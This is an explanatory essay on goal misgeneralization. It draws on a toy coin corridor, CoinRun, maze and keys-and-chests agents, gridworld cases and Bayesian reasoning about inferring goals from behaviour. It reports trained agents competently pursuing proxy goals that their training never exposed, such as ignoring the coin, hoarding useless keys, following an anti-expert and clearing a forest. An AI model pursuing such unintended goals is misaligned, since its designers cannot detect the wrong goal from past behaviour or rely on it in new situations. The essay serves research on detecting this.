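# Goals that fit everything an agent has done and differ only in situations it has not met

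## What does it mean for two goals to agree on everything an agent has done?

An observer often has to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program that acts, such as one that plays a video game. Economists study this inference under the name of revealed preference, and machine learning researchers study it as inverse reinforcement learning. Both fields face the difficulty that two different goals can produce the same actions in every situation the agent has met and opposite actions in situations it has not met. An observer who has picked the wrong goal will predict the agent correctly until one of those new situations comes up.

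The main reason to attribute a goal to an agent is to predict what it will do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. This works on people almost all the time. It also works on a chess computer. An observer can predict that the computer will leave a knight alone if taking it would lose it a rook, without understanding the circuits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give much the same reason for attributing goals to AI systems, because doing so allows reasonable predictions about new situations, including ones where thorough safety testing isn't possible. In a familiar situation, the observer hardly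 needs the goal and can instead look at what the agent did last time.

An observer can attribute a goal in this sense while assuming very little about the agent's internal workings. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour in a setting as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. They note that several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. A goal hypothesis is one of these goals, which an observer attributes to an agent to explain and predict its actions.

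### A corridor with a coin

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 5 and can step left or right. A coin lies somewhere in the corridor. The agent can see the coin, which vanishes when the agent steps on it. An episode ends when the agent reaches either end of the corridor.

A *situation* is whatever bears on the agent's choice at a given moment, here its own cell and the coin's. The *actions* are left and right. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. A *reward* is a number that follows each step: suppose the designers pay 1 for stepping on the coin and 0 for anything else. Rewards that come later usually count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the total for an episode is

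$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected total. With the coin at 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, five steps straight to the right earn $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. An agent that first moves one cell to the left takes two extra steps and earns $0.9^6$, or about 0.53. So the optimal policy is to move right at every step.

Training adjusts the policy so that it earns more reward. The *training distribution* is the mix of situations that come up during training, and the *deployment distribution* is the mix the agent meets once people put it to use. The two can differ. A situation is *off-distribution* if it comes from a different range or mix than the one behind the agent's past behaviour. In the corridor, the training distribution is as narrow as it could be, because the coin lies at 10 in every episode.

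Now suppose an observer has watched a thousand of these episodes. The record consists of the situations the agent has met and what it did in them. In this record, the agent starts at cell 5, walks right and picks up the coin. Two hypotheses about its goal are "reach the coin" and "reach the right end". An agent with either goal would go right from cells 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If the second goal gives a reward of 1 for arriving at cell 10, then with the coin at 10 the two goals also give equal rewards after every step the agent could take, including steps it never took.

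If the coin is at 0 instead, an agent that wants the coin turns left, while an agent that wants the right end walks right, away from it. A situation in which two goal hypotheses imply different actions is a *separating situation*.

If the designers wanted an agent that collects coins, then "reach the coin" is the *intended goal* and "reach the right end" is a *proxy goal*, which earns about the same reward in training but diverges from the intended goal elsewhere. The corridor is a simplified version of the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right end, then moved the coin. They use the term "goal misgeneralization", borrowed from Shah and colleagues, for when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal there, even though the feedback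 in training was correct.

Most new situations don't reveal which of the two goals an agent has. If the agent starts at cell 2 with the coin at cell 10, which it has never experienced, it should go right under both hypotheses. If it still starts at cell 5 but the coin is at cell 8, both kinds of agent walk right and pick up the coin after three steps. They can differ only after that, when the coin-seeker has nothing left to gain and may do anything, while the other agent walks on to the end. The two set off in opposite directions only if the coin is to the agent's left.

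The example also depends on the agent seeing the coin. An agent that wanted the coin but believed that coins always lie at 10 would go right even with the coin at 0. It would be mistaken about where the coin was, though its goal would be just what the designers intended. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who knows exactly what quantity an agent maximises may still be unable to predict its future choices if the observer is unsure what the agent believes. Letting the agent see the coin clearly rules out this separate problem in the corridor.

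The last assumption is that the agent's goal is fixed. Moving the coin to 0 does not change it. If the agent then walks right, it had the other goal all along, and the earlier episodes could not have revealed this. Real systems can break this assumption. Shah and colleagues describe a tree-chopping agent that keeps learning as it works, with no separation between training and use, so its goal may change from one week to the next. An observer who mispredicts such an agent may have been right about its earlier goal. If the goal is fixed, a wrong prediction means the observer's hypothesis was wrong from the start, even though it fitted everything the agent had done.

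### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the general definition. Take an environment and a set $S$ of distributions on which training can draw. Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde U$ some other utility function (a utility function does the same job as a reward, scoring what happens). The environment is ambiguous between the two if, for every distribution $\sigma$ in $S$, they have the same set of optimal policies:

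$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S.$$

This is called *goal-environment ambiguity*. The name fits because the ambiguity depends on the environment as well as the goals. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" are both clear goals, and they are indistinguishable only in an environment where the coin never moves. Adding one distribution with the coin at 0 to the set $S$ would end the ambiguity.

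Ambiguity alone does no damage, since the two goals might also agree everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues therefore add a second condition. The function $\tilde U$ *substantially diverges* from $U$ if there is some distribution on which every policy that maximises $\tilde U$ does very badly by the standard of $U$. If the environment is ambiguous between the two, that distribution has to lie outside $S$, because inside $S$ the best policies for one are the best policies for the other. The definition sets no threshold for "very badly", so readers have to judge for themselves. The corridor meets the condition on any reasonable reading, because with the coin at 0, an agent that heads straight for the right end collects no coin reward, while the best policy would collect 0.66.

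In their more realistic example, a program learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that a human engineer supplies. If every training label is right, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" have the same optimal policies in training. They differ on code whose bug is too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where a second opinion would be most useful. These two conditions, agreement in training and disagreement outside it, are the premises of an impossibility result about what training can guarantee.

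The definition compares whole sets of optimal policies, but an observer sees only one agent's moves in the situations it happened to visit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a record of such moves as a partial policy, which leaves out every state the agent did not pass through. They count a reward as consistent with the record if at least one optimal policy for that reward matches the recorded moves. Even more goals fit under this test because it is looser than the definition.

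### Differences that never change a choice

Some of these extra goals are no cause for concern, because they never change what an agent does. For example, a reward function that gives 100 for the coin instead of 1 is technically different, but any agent would act the same way under either. No record of an agent's behavior could therefore show which of the two it has.

Amin and Singh separate this from the ambiguity that matters. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in *every* environment that one could build on the same states, whatever the actions lead to and whatever the discount. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant always gives an equivalent reward:

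$$R \;\equiv\; \alpha R + c, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Rescaling only changes the units, as from dollars to cents. Adding $c$ at every step adds $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$ to the total of every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. (This argument requires the rewards to continue forever, because in a game that can end early, a constant bonus per step gives the agent a reason to prolong it.) Four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore give the agent the same incentives as four states worth 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh also prove the converse, that rewards equivalent in this way differ only by shifts and rescalings.

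Amin and Singh call this kind of non-uniqueness *representational unidentifiability*, and they also apply the term to an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. Such an agent is indifferent between all policies, so anything it does is optimal, including whatever is in the record. No experiment can exclude this hypothesis. But an observer can't use it to predict what the agent will do, which is the purpose of a goal hypothesis, and Amin and Singh don't require an inference method to detect it.

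The other kind is *experimental unidentifiability*, in which two rewards both fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different choices in some environment that nobody has tried. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a grid of squares and walls, where an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, a little less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Its behaviour in the original grid fits both explanations. After someone moves the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y. Similarly, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" fit the same behaviour until someone moves the coin.

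How much ambiguity an observer can accept depends on how the inferred goal will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity as unproblematic when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended application. This standard is sensible, but its guarantee may not hold if the application changes. For example, a reward function might give a reward of a million for walking through the side wall of the corridor at cell 7. This has no effect while the wall is solid, but if someone cuts a door there, the agent will head for it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a more general result. If actions have different effects than they had where the observer collected the data, even in a single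 state, two rewards that fitted the behaviour equally well can, in the worst case, be as far apart as the paper's measure of distance permits. Only representational ambiguity is therefore safe to ignore in all circumstances. The hidden million is an example of experimental ambiguity, which is the only kind that can make a prediction fail.

### Near agreement, and what makes a situation decisive

In the corridor, the two goals agree exactly because the coin is always at 10. Agreement is rarely exact in training environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese" that occasionally fails, both during training and afterwards.

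They describe such cases with a few numbers. In a share $\alpha$ of the training situations, pursuing the proxy can lose more than some amount $C$ of intended reward, and in the rest it loses none. In deployment the share is $\beta$, which is larger. Agreement is exact when $\alpha = 0$, but near agreement, with $\alpha$ slightly above zero, can in practice be almost as bad. If the coin lies at 0 in one training episode out of a thousand, an agent that always walks right still collects 999 coins in a thousand episodes, an average of 0.999 out of a possible 1, ignoring discounting. Training never reaches a perfect average, and if it stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible one, it can end with this agent. In a deployment where the coin lies at 0 nine times out of ten, the agent misses nine coins out of ten.

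For the observer, though, exact and near agreement are very different, because only near agreement leaves situations in the record that separate the two goals. About one episode in every thousand is informative, and an observer who knows to look for these episodes can see what the agent did in them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a situation as harmless if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. They deliberately do not require the reverse. The coin at cell 8 meets this condition. Any agent that heads straight for the right end picks up the coin on the way, so training does not correct the right-end agent. An observer might still learn something about an agent's goal there if the agent picked up the coin and then turned back to the left.

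Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure how much is at stake by *regret*, the gap between the reward the best policy would get in a situation and the reward the agent's policy gets, both judged by the intended goal. When an ordinary coin lies at 0, the right-end agent's regret is only one coin. If the coin is instead worth 1,000 when it lies at 0, still one episode in a thousand, those episodes carry about as much expected reward as all the others together, and a record of several hundred episodes may well not include one. A *decisive situation* is a separating situation like that one, in which a great deal depends on which goal the agent has. Competence raises the stakes further because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent that is good at pursuing the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while one that merely breaks down in unfamiliar surroundings risks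 only accidents from incompetence.

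## What did trained agents do when the two goals came apart?

In 2021 Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments on which of the two goals a learning system would acquire. They trained neural networks to play CoinRun and other simple video games, then tested them in situations where the two goals required different actions. In every game the agents kept their skills and mostly pursued the proxy. Other researchers have since retrained or re-examined several of these agents, and their results make it less clear exactly which goal each agent had.

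### CoinRun with the coin moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin. It sees only the pixels on the screen. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and no other reward. CoinRun is part of Procgen, a suite of arcade games in which a program generates every level, so an agent can't do well by memorising a sequence of moves. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still dodged and jumped competently to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin.

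An agent that runs the length of a level will hit many coins by accident, so the number it collects is weak evidence that it was pursuing them. The researchers estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would still pick it up. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the far end missed it slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report retraining the agent and testing it on 50,000 levels with the coin at random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. They suggest that the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so it probably covered more of each level and passed more coins. A slight attraction to the coin might also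 explain the difference, but in one episode the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

If a blind policy plays as well as the trained agent, better survival can't explain the trained agent's surplus over it. The two teams also used different baselines. But Shah and colleagues replicated CoinRun too, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the coin attracts these agents only weakly, if at all.

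The failure is easy to prevent for someone who knows which situations to add to training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and more randomness helped further. Shah and colleagues prevented the failure by spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level. Randomizing 2% of the levels corrected most of the failure even though very little reward depended on it. If an agent that always runs right picks up about half of the randomly placed coins, as Armstrong's baseline did, it misses only about one coin in a hundred over the whole of training.

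*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, identified by a high measure of the agent's uncertainty. Asking for help improved their scores, but measures based on the network's internal state tended to trigger a request only after the agent had made its mistake. Further analysis suggested that the network did not represent the coin at all. It had not needed to during training, because the coin was always next to the wall.

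### A wall the agent could walk through

The results of moving the coin count heavily against "reach the coin", but they fit several other hypotheses. The agent might be trying to move right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. Both goals lead to the same behavior wherever the coin is, because the wall is always on the right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished them by making the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

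The same experiment also revealed a mismatch between two parts of the network that are trained together, the *actor* and the *critic*. The actor chooses the agent's moves. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current state, and training uses these estimates to identify which moves led to better results than expected. After training, the critic has no influence on what the agent does.

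On 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor then kept the agent moving, away from the state the critic rated highest. So the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right, a difference that had never mattered in training. An agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal in new situations even if its critic had learned the correct values.

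The permeable wall also leaves more than one goal possible. "Move right" and "get as far as possible from the starting point" both fit all 114 passages, because the agent always starts on the left. Separating them would require starting the agent at the right-hand end, where it should stay if its goal is to move right and leave if its goal is to get far from its starting point. Langosco and colleagues recognise that other objectives might explain what their agents did, and they aim only to show that a plausible proxy exists in each game.

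### Cheese in the corner

In the second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

This proxy was harder to train away than the one in CoinRun. In further runs, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right during training, and varied the size of the region. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer predicted the cheese's exact position. One likely reason is that when the cheese was not in the corner, it was only a few squares away, so an agent lost little by heading for the corner first and looking for the cheese when it got close.

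Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found similar behaviour in one of Langosco's networks, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner divided at some point, and it went to the cheese in about 71% of them. A simple statistical model predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The model used the distance from the corner to the cheese, and the distance from the fork to the cheese both in a straight line and in steps. For a given number of steps, the agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer to the fork in a straight line, and so looked closer on the screen.

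Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. The agent's goal can still be treated as fixed, because the network itself was the same in every maze, but "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are both wrong descriptions of it. A better hypothesis is roughly that the agent goes for the cheese when it is near and for the corner otherwise. Since the cheese was always near the corner in training, this hypothesis fits the training record as well as the two simple ones do, and an observer comparing only those two would have missed it.

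### A yellow gem or a red line

In a second version of the maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so the agent could not rely on position to find it. In the test, Langosco and colleagues replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the line to get to the gem. The training reward fitted both goals, so this choice was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

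*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports two problems with the natural interpretation that the agent had learned to pursue yellow things. The first is a flaw in the test. The software shrinks the image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent sees it, and this made line-shaped objects vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. In many of the original trials, the agent may have gone for the gem because it could not see the line.

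Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze without this flaw, with both objects always visible and the colours pure. Most of their agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but that preference depended on the format of the network's input. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high red and green values and a low blue value, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green grid. Either method works in every training maze. An agent that relies on the green grid will readily notice a yellow gem but may hardly notice a red line.

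To test this, the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. When they swapped the red line for a green one, many of these agents chose the line over the gem, which looks like a preference for shape. On a plain black background, about as many agents preferred a green line to a red one as preferred the reverse, and many had no strong preference. The agents that favoured green lines also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts, though the fit was only moderate ($R^2 = 0.56$). At least one agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to the yellow gem, so it may really have learned something about shape.

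So "pursues yellow things" was a human description of behaviour that came from a different rule. The experiment also shows that testing one agent once can mislead researchers about the training method. Langosco and colleagues had found the preference for the gem in several training runs, and it is common. But in a further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Studying the other 511 would have given an observer little reason to expect this.

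### Keys and chests

In the last of the Procgen games, unlike the others, the proxy never matched the intended goal perfectly. The agent walks through a maze with keys and chests. It earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were nearly always worth picking up. In the test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio.

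The agent collected every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent comes across them more often than it opens chests.

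Agents that score badly might have learned the wrong goal, or they might just be clumsy in an unfamiliar maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this in 2025, when they reproduced the game to test a training method based on minimax regret. They admit that the proxy is hard to define here, so they counted the keys each agent carried. Their test mazes had at most three chests within reach, so a fourth key was useless. The counts suggested that the agents that scored badly were still competently collecting keys.

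### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

A general definition has to draw the same distinction. Langosco and colleagues do so by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through its environment. One explanation is that the path comes from an *agent*, something that acts to achieve a goal. The other is that it comes from a *device*, a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action. Write $\tau$ for the path, $R$ for a possible goal and $d$ for a possible device. Averaging over all the goals and all the devices, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand, gives two probabilities:

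$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets little reward in the test and if, on average over its test paths, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$, which means its behaviour is easier to explain by a goal than by a mechanical rule.

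The researchers tested the definition in a 20×20 grid. The candidate goals were all the squares the agent could reach, each equally likely beforehand. They assumed that an agent usually takes the best step toward its goal and otherwise takes a random one, and they averaged over every possible rate of random steps. The devices could detect only what kind of square lay directly ahead: empty, wall, start or goal. The researchers then generated four kinds of path and calculated both probabilities for each. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

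| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, agent reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates the breakdown in the third row from the other three rows. It can't by itself separate the second row from the fourth, because both paths are clearly directed at a goal and only the low reward marks the second as a failure. A program generated all four kinds of path to specification, so the table shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly but adds no evidence about what trained networks do.

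The result also depends on the environment. In the straight corridor of eleven cells, the device "always step right" explains a walk to the right-hand end just as well as the goal "reach the right end". If the only options under each explanation are left and right, the two averages are equal. The agent explanation does better in the grid because reaching a given square takes different turns from different starting points, and a rule based only on the next square can't produce them. Langosco and colleagues add that sensible priors over goals are hard to choose in complex environments, and that the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

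Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without these probabilities. Their definition requires that a model do badly in the test, behave consistently with some other goal there, and have the capabilities needed for the intended goal. A model has a capability if it would need only a little extra tuning to do the task well, compared with the training needed to learn the task from scratch.

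The last requirement excludes some cases that Langosco's definition includes. An agent that can't see a red line may walk purposefully to a yellow gem and get no reward. It has misgeneralized its goal by Langosco's test, but by Shah's it may only lack the ability to find lines. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied clearly meets the requirement, since the same network went to the cheese in most mazes. It is less clear whether the CoinRun agent does. If its network does not represent the coin, it would first have to learn to detect coins. The success of the 2% training does not show how quickly it could learn this, because those agents saw coins in odd places throughout their training.

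Theorists can avoid this difficulty by assumption. Friedl and colleagues, for example, work with agents that are *robustly capable*, meaning that they produce an optimal policy for every possible shift in the environment. None of the networks described here comes close to meeting that standard, and even the agent that preferred yellow gems occasionally got stuck in a corner.

### Monsters, trees and a bad guide

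In the Procgen games, the two goals led to different behavior after someone moved an object or changed a ratio. Shah and colleagues show that this can also happen when nobody rearranges anything. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns reward for collecting apples and loses reward whenever a monster attacks it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster attacks an agent with a shield, the attack destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and then concentrate on apples.

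One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps. Monsters are almost always around for that long, so "collect apples and avoid monsters" and "collect apples and shields" lead to much the same actions. When the agent then played for 200 steps, it kept picking up shields after the monsters had gone, although it could no longer use them and could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on longer episodes learned to stop collecting shields at that point. The 200-step episodes had the same rules, objects and opening as the training episodes, and the situation that separated the two goals arose only in the later steps, which this agent's training had always cut off.

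In Tree Gridworld, the tree-chopping agent keeps learning as it works and brings about the new situation itself. It earns reward for chopping, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. At first it chops too slowly to harm the forest, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop at a rate the forest can sustain" lead to the same behaviour. As its skill improves, it clears the forest, and its reward falls to almost nothing for a long time. Eventually its goal changes and it learns to leave enough trees standing. But the goal of chopping as fast as possible explains everything it did up to the collapse, and a record of its early behaviour would contain no situation in which that goal did damage.

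A third agent learned to follow others. It had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional landscape in an order that changed from episode to episode, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, it could earn full reward by following an expert bot that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly. It could observe these penalties, and an agent with the intended goal would have taken them as a sign to stop following the bot and explore for itself.

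In the fourth case, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression such as $x + y - 3$ by first asking the user for the two unknown values. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were no unknowns, it tended to ask a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was. All ten examples had unknowns, so they fit both the goal of asking for missing values before calculating and the goal of always asking something first.

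Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to fail, and Langosco's team built its tests for the same purpose. These experiments therefore show that standard training methods can produce a competent agent with an unintended goal, but not how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it. The recent *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a broader sample of more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 new environments.

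Some reported cases are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the agent may have learned a route and not a goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent on a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The agent failed once they moved. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because without it an agent tends to memorise a sequence of moves.

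### Is "goal" too strong a word?

The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to the better-known examples. The CoinRun network has no memory and responds to one image at a time. Running right and jumping over things sounds more like a habit than a goal, and calling it a goal may suggest plans and desires that nobody has found in the network.

Both teams reply that they use "goal" in a more modest sense. Langosco and colleagues apply it to behaviour that looks directed at something, and state that their work does not demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Shah and colleagues also go by behaviour alone, much as in Dennett's intentional stance.

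A goal hypothesis is worth having if it predicts behaviour that a description of habits would get wrong, and the examples meet this standard to different degrees. The maze agent needs different turns in every maze to get to the corner, so a habit of turning one way would not take it there, but "reach the corner" predicts its path in many mazes it has never seen. The agent that follows the anti-expert likewise has to go wherever its partner goes. Describing the agent as having a goal adds much less in CoinRun. When that agent went through the permeable wall, it did what a habit of moving right would produce, and an agent whose goal was the end of the level would have had no reason to continue. A level where the agent had to go a long way left before it could reach the right-hand end would test this, since an agent with a goal should take the detour and one with only a habit should get stuck.

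## Does a longer record settle which goal the agent has?

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and discovered that their agents were not after it. An observer who can only watch can't run that test. Watching for longer doesn't help if two goals agree in every situation the agent meets, even though a long enough series of tosses reveals whether a coin is biased. A short calculation shows why more watching doesn't distinguish the goals.

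### Bayes' rule in the corridor

Bayes' rule relates what an observer should believe after seeing some evidence to what they believed before. It is simplest in terms of odds. Let $C$ be the hypothesis "reach the coin", $E$ the hypothesis "reach the right end", and $D$ the record. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(C\mid D)}{P(E\mid D)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid E)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(C)}{P(E)}}_{\text{prior odds}}$$

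The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the record is under one goal hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other. A record is a string of situations and actions, and its probability is a product with one factor for each. The factors for the situations depend on where the coin lies and what a step does, which are the same whatever the agent wants, so they cancel. Only the actions are left:

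$$\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid E)} \;=\; \prod_t \frac{P(a_t\mid s_t, C)}{P(a_t\mid s_t, E)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the agent did in it.

With the coin always at cell 10, an agent with either goal walks right from cell 5. Every factor in the product is 1, so a thousand episodes of five steps each only multiply 5,000 ones together. An observer who began with odds of 9 to 1 for "reach the coin" would still have the same odds after a million episodes. Whether something like the simplicity of one goal could justify those starting odds is a separate question. The agent's mistakes don't help distinguish the goals either, because both goals give the same reward after every step here, so a clumsy agent should make mistakes equally often whichever goal it has.

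The record does rule out other explanations. Suppose the observer had also considered an agent that steps left or right at random, and had given 50% to that, 45% to the coin and 5% to the right end. A random walker goes straight from cell 5 to cell 10 in only one episode out of 32, so ten perfect episodes in a row almost eliminate that explanation. The observer now gives 90% to the coin and 10% to the right end. The record has doubled their confidence that the agent wants the coin, but it has also doubled the probability they give to a competent agent with the wrong goal.

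A long record can also separate two goals whose predictions differ only slightly. Suppose coin-seekers take a wrong turn in 1% of episodes and agents heading for the right end do so in 2%. A thousand episodes with ten wrong turns are then about 23 times as probable under the coin hypothesis, which raises the odds in its favor from 9 to 1 to roughly 200 to 1. But the observer would have to know both error rates in advance, and if they swapped the two rates, the same record would mislead them just as strongly.

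### One informative episode in a thousand

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied near agreement, in which the proxy goal occasionally fails in training. Suppose the coin lies on the left, at 0, in one episode out of a thousand on average. The probability that a thousand episodes include no such case is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. An observer with that record still has odds of 9 to 1, because the coin was equally likely to stay on the right under both hypotheses. The observer would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the coin on the left at least once.

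When one does turn up, it outweighs everything else in the record. Suppose the agent sets off in the wrong direction 1% of the time. With the coin on the left, an agent that wants the coin goes right with probability 0.01, and an agent that wants the right end does so with probability 0.99. If the observer sees it go right, the odds become

$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{0.01}{0.99} \;=\; \frac{1}{11}.$$

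A second such episode would bring the odds to 1 to 1,089. If the agent had gone left in the first one, the odds would have risen to 891 to 1. An observer learns more about the goal from a single episode with the coin on the left than from a thousand episodes without one, so the number of episodes is a poor measure of how much the observer has learned.

These figures depend on the 1% error rate, which fits an agent that makes occasional mistakes in familiar surroundings. Coins on the left are rare, so even an agent that wanted coins might handle one badly. If the observer thinks such an agent would go the wrong way 30% of the time, one episode moves the odds only from 9 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. Repeating the episode would also move the odds less than multiplying by 30% each time, because an agent that overlooked the coin once for lack of practice would probably overlook it again.

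### What merging of opinions guarantees

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 seems to offer more hope. Two observers watch the same endless sequence of events. They start with different beliefs, $P$ and $Q$, about how the whole sequence will go, and both update by Bayes' rule. After $n$ observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, their disagreement is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event $A$:

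$$d_n \;=\; \sup_A\, \bigl|\,P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\bigr|$$

The theorem requires that $Q$ be *absolutely continuous* with respect to $P$, which means that any event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. Under this condition, $d_n$ goes to zero with probability 1 under $Q$. If $Q$ is the process that produces the events, an observer who has not ruled out anything that can happen will end up with accurate forecasts.

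The observer in the corridor meets the condition, since they give some probability to both goals and one of them is true. But the theorem concerns only forecasts of the sequence the observer watches. If the coin always stays at 10, the observer's forecasts are accurate from the first episode, and the odds between the goals never change.

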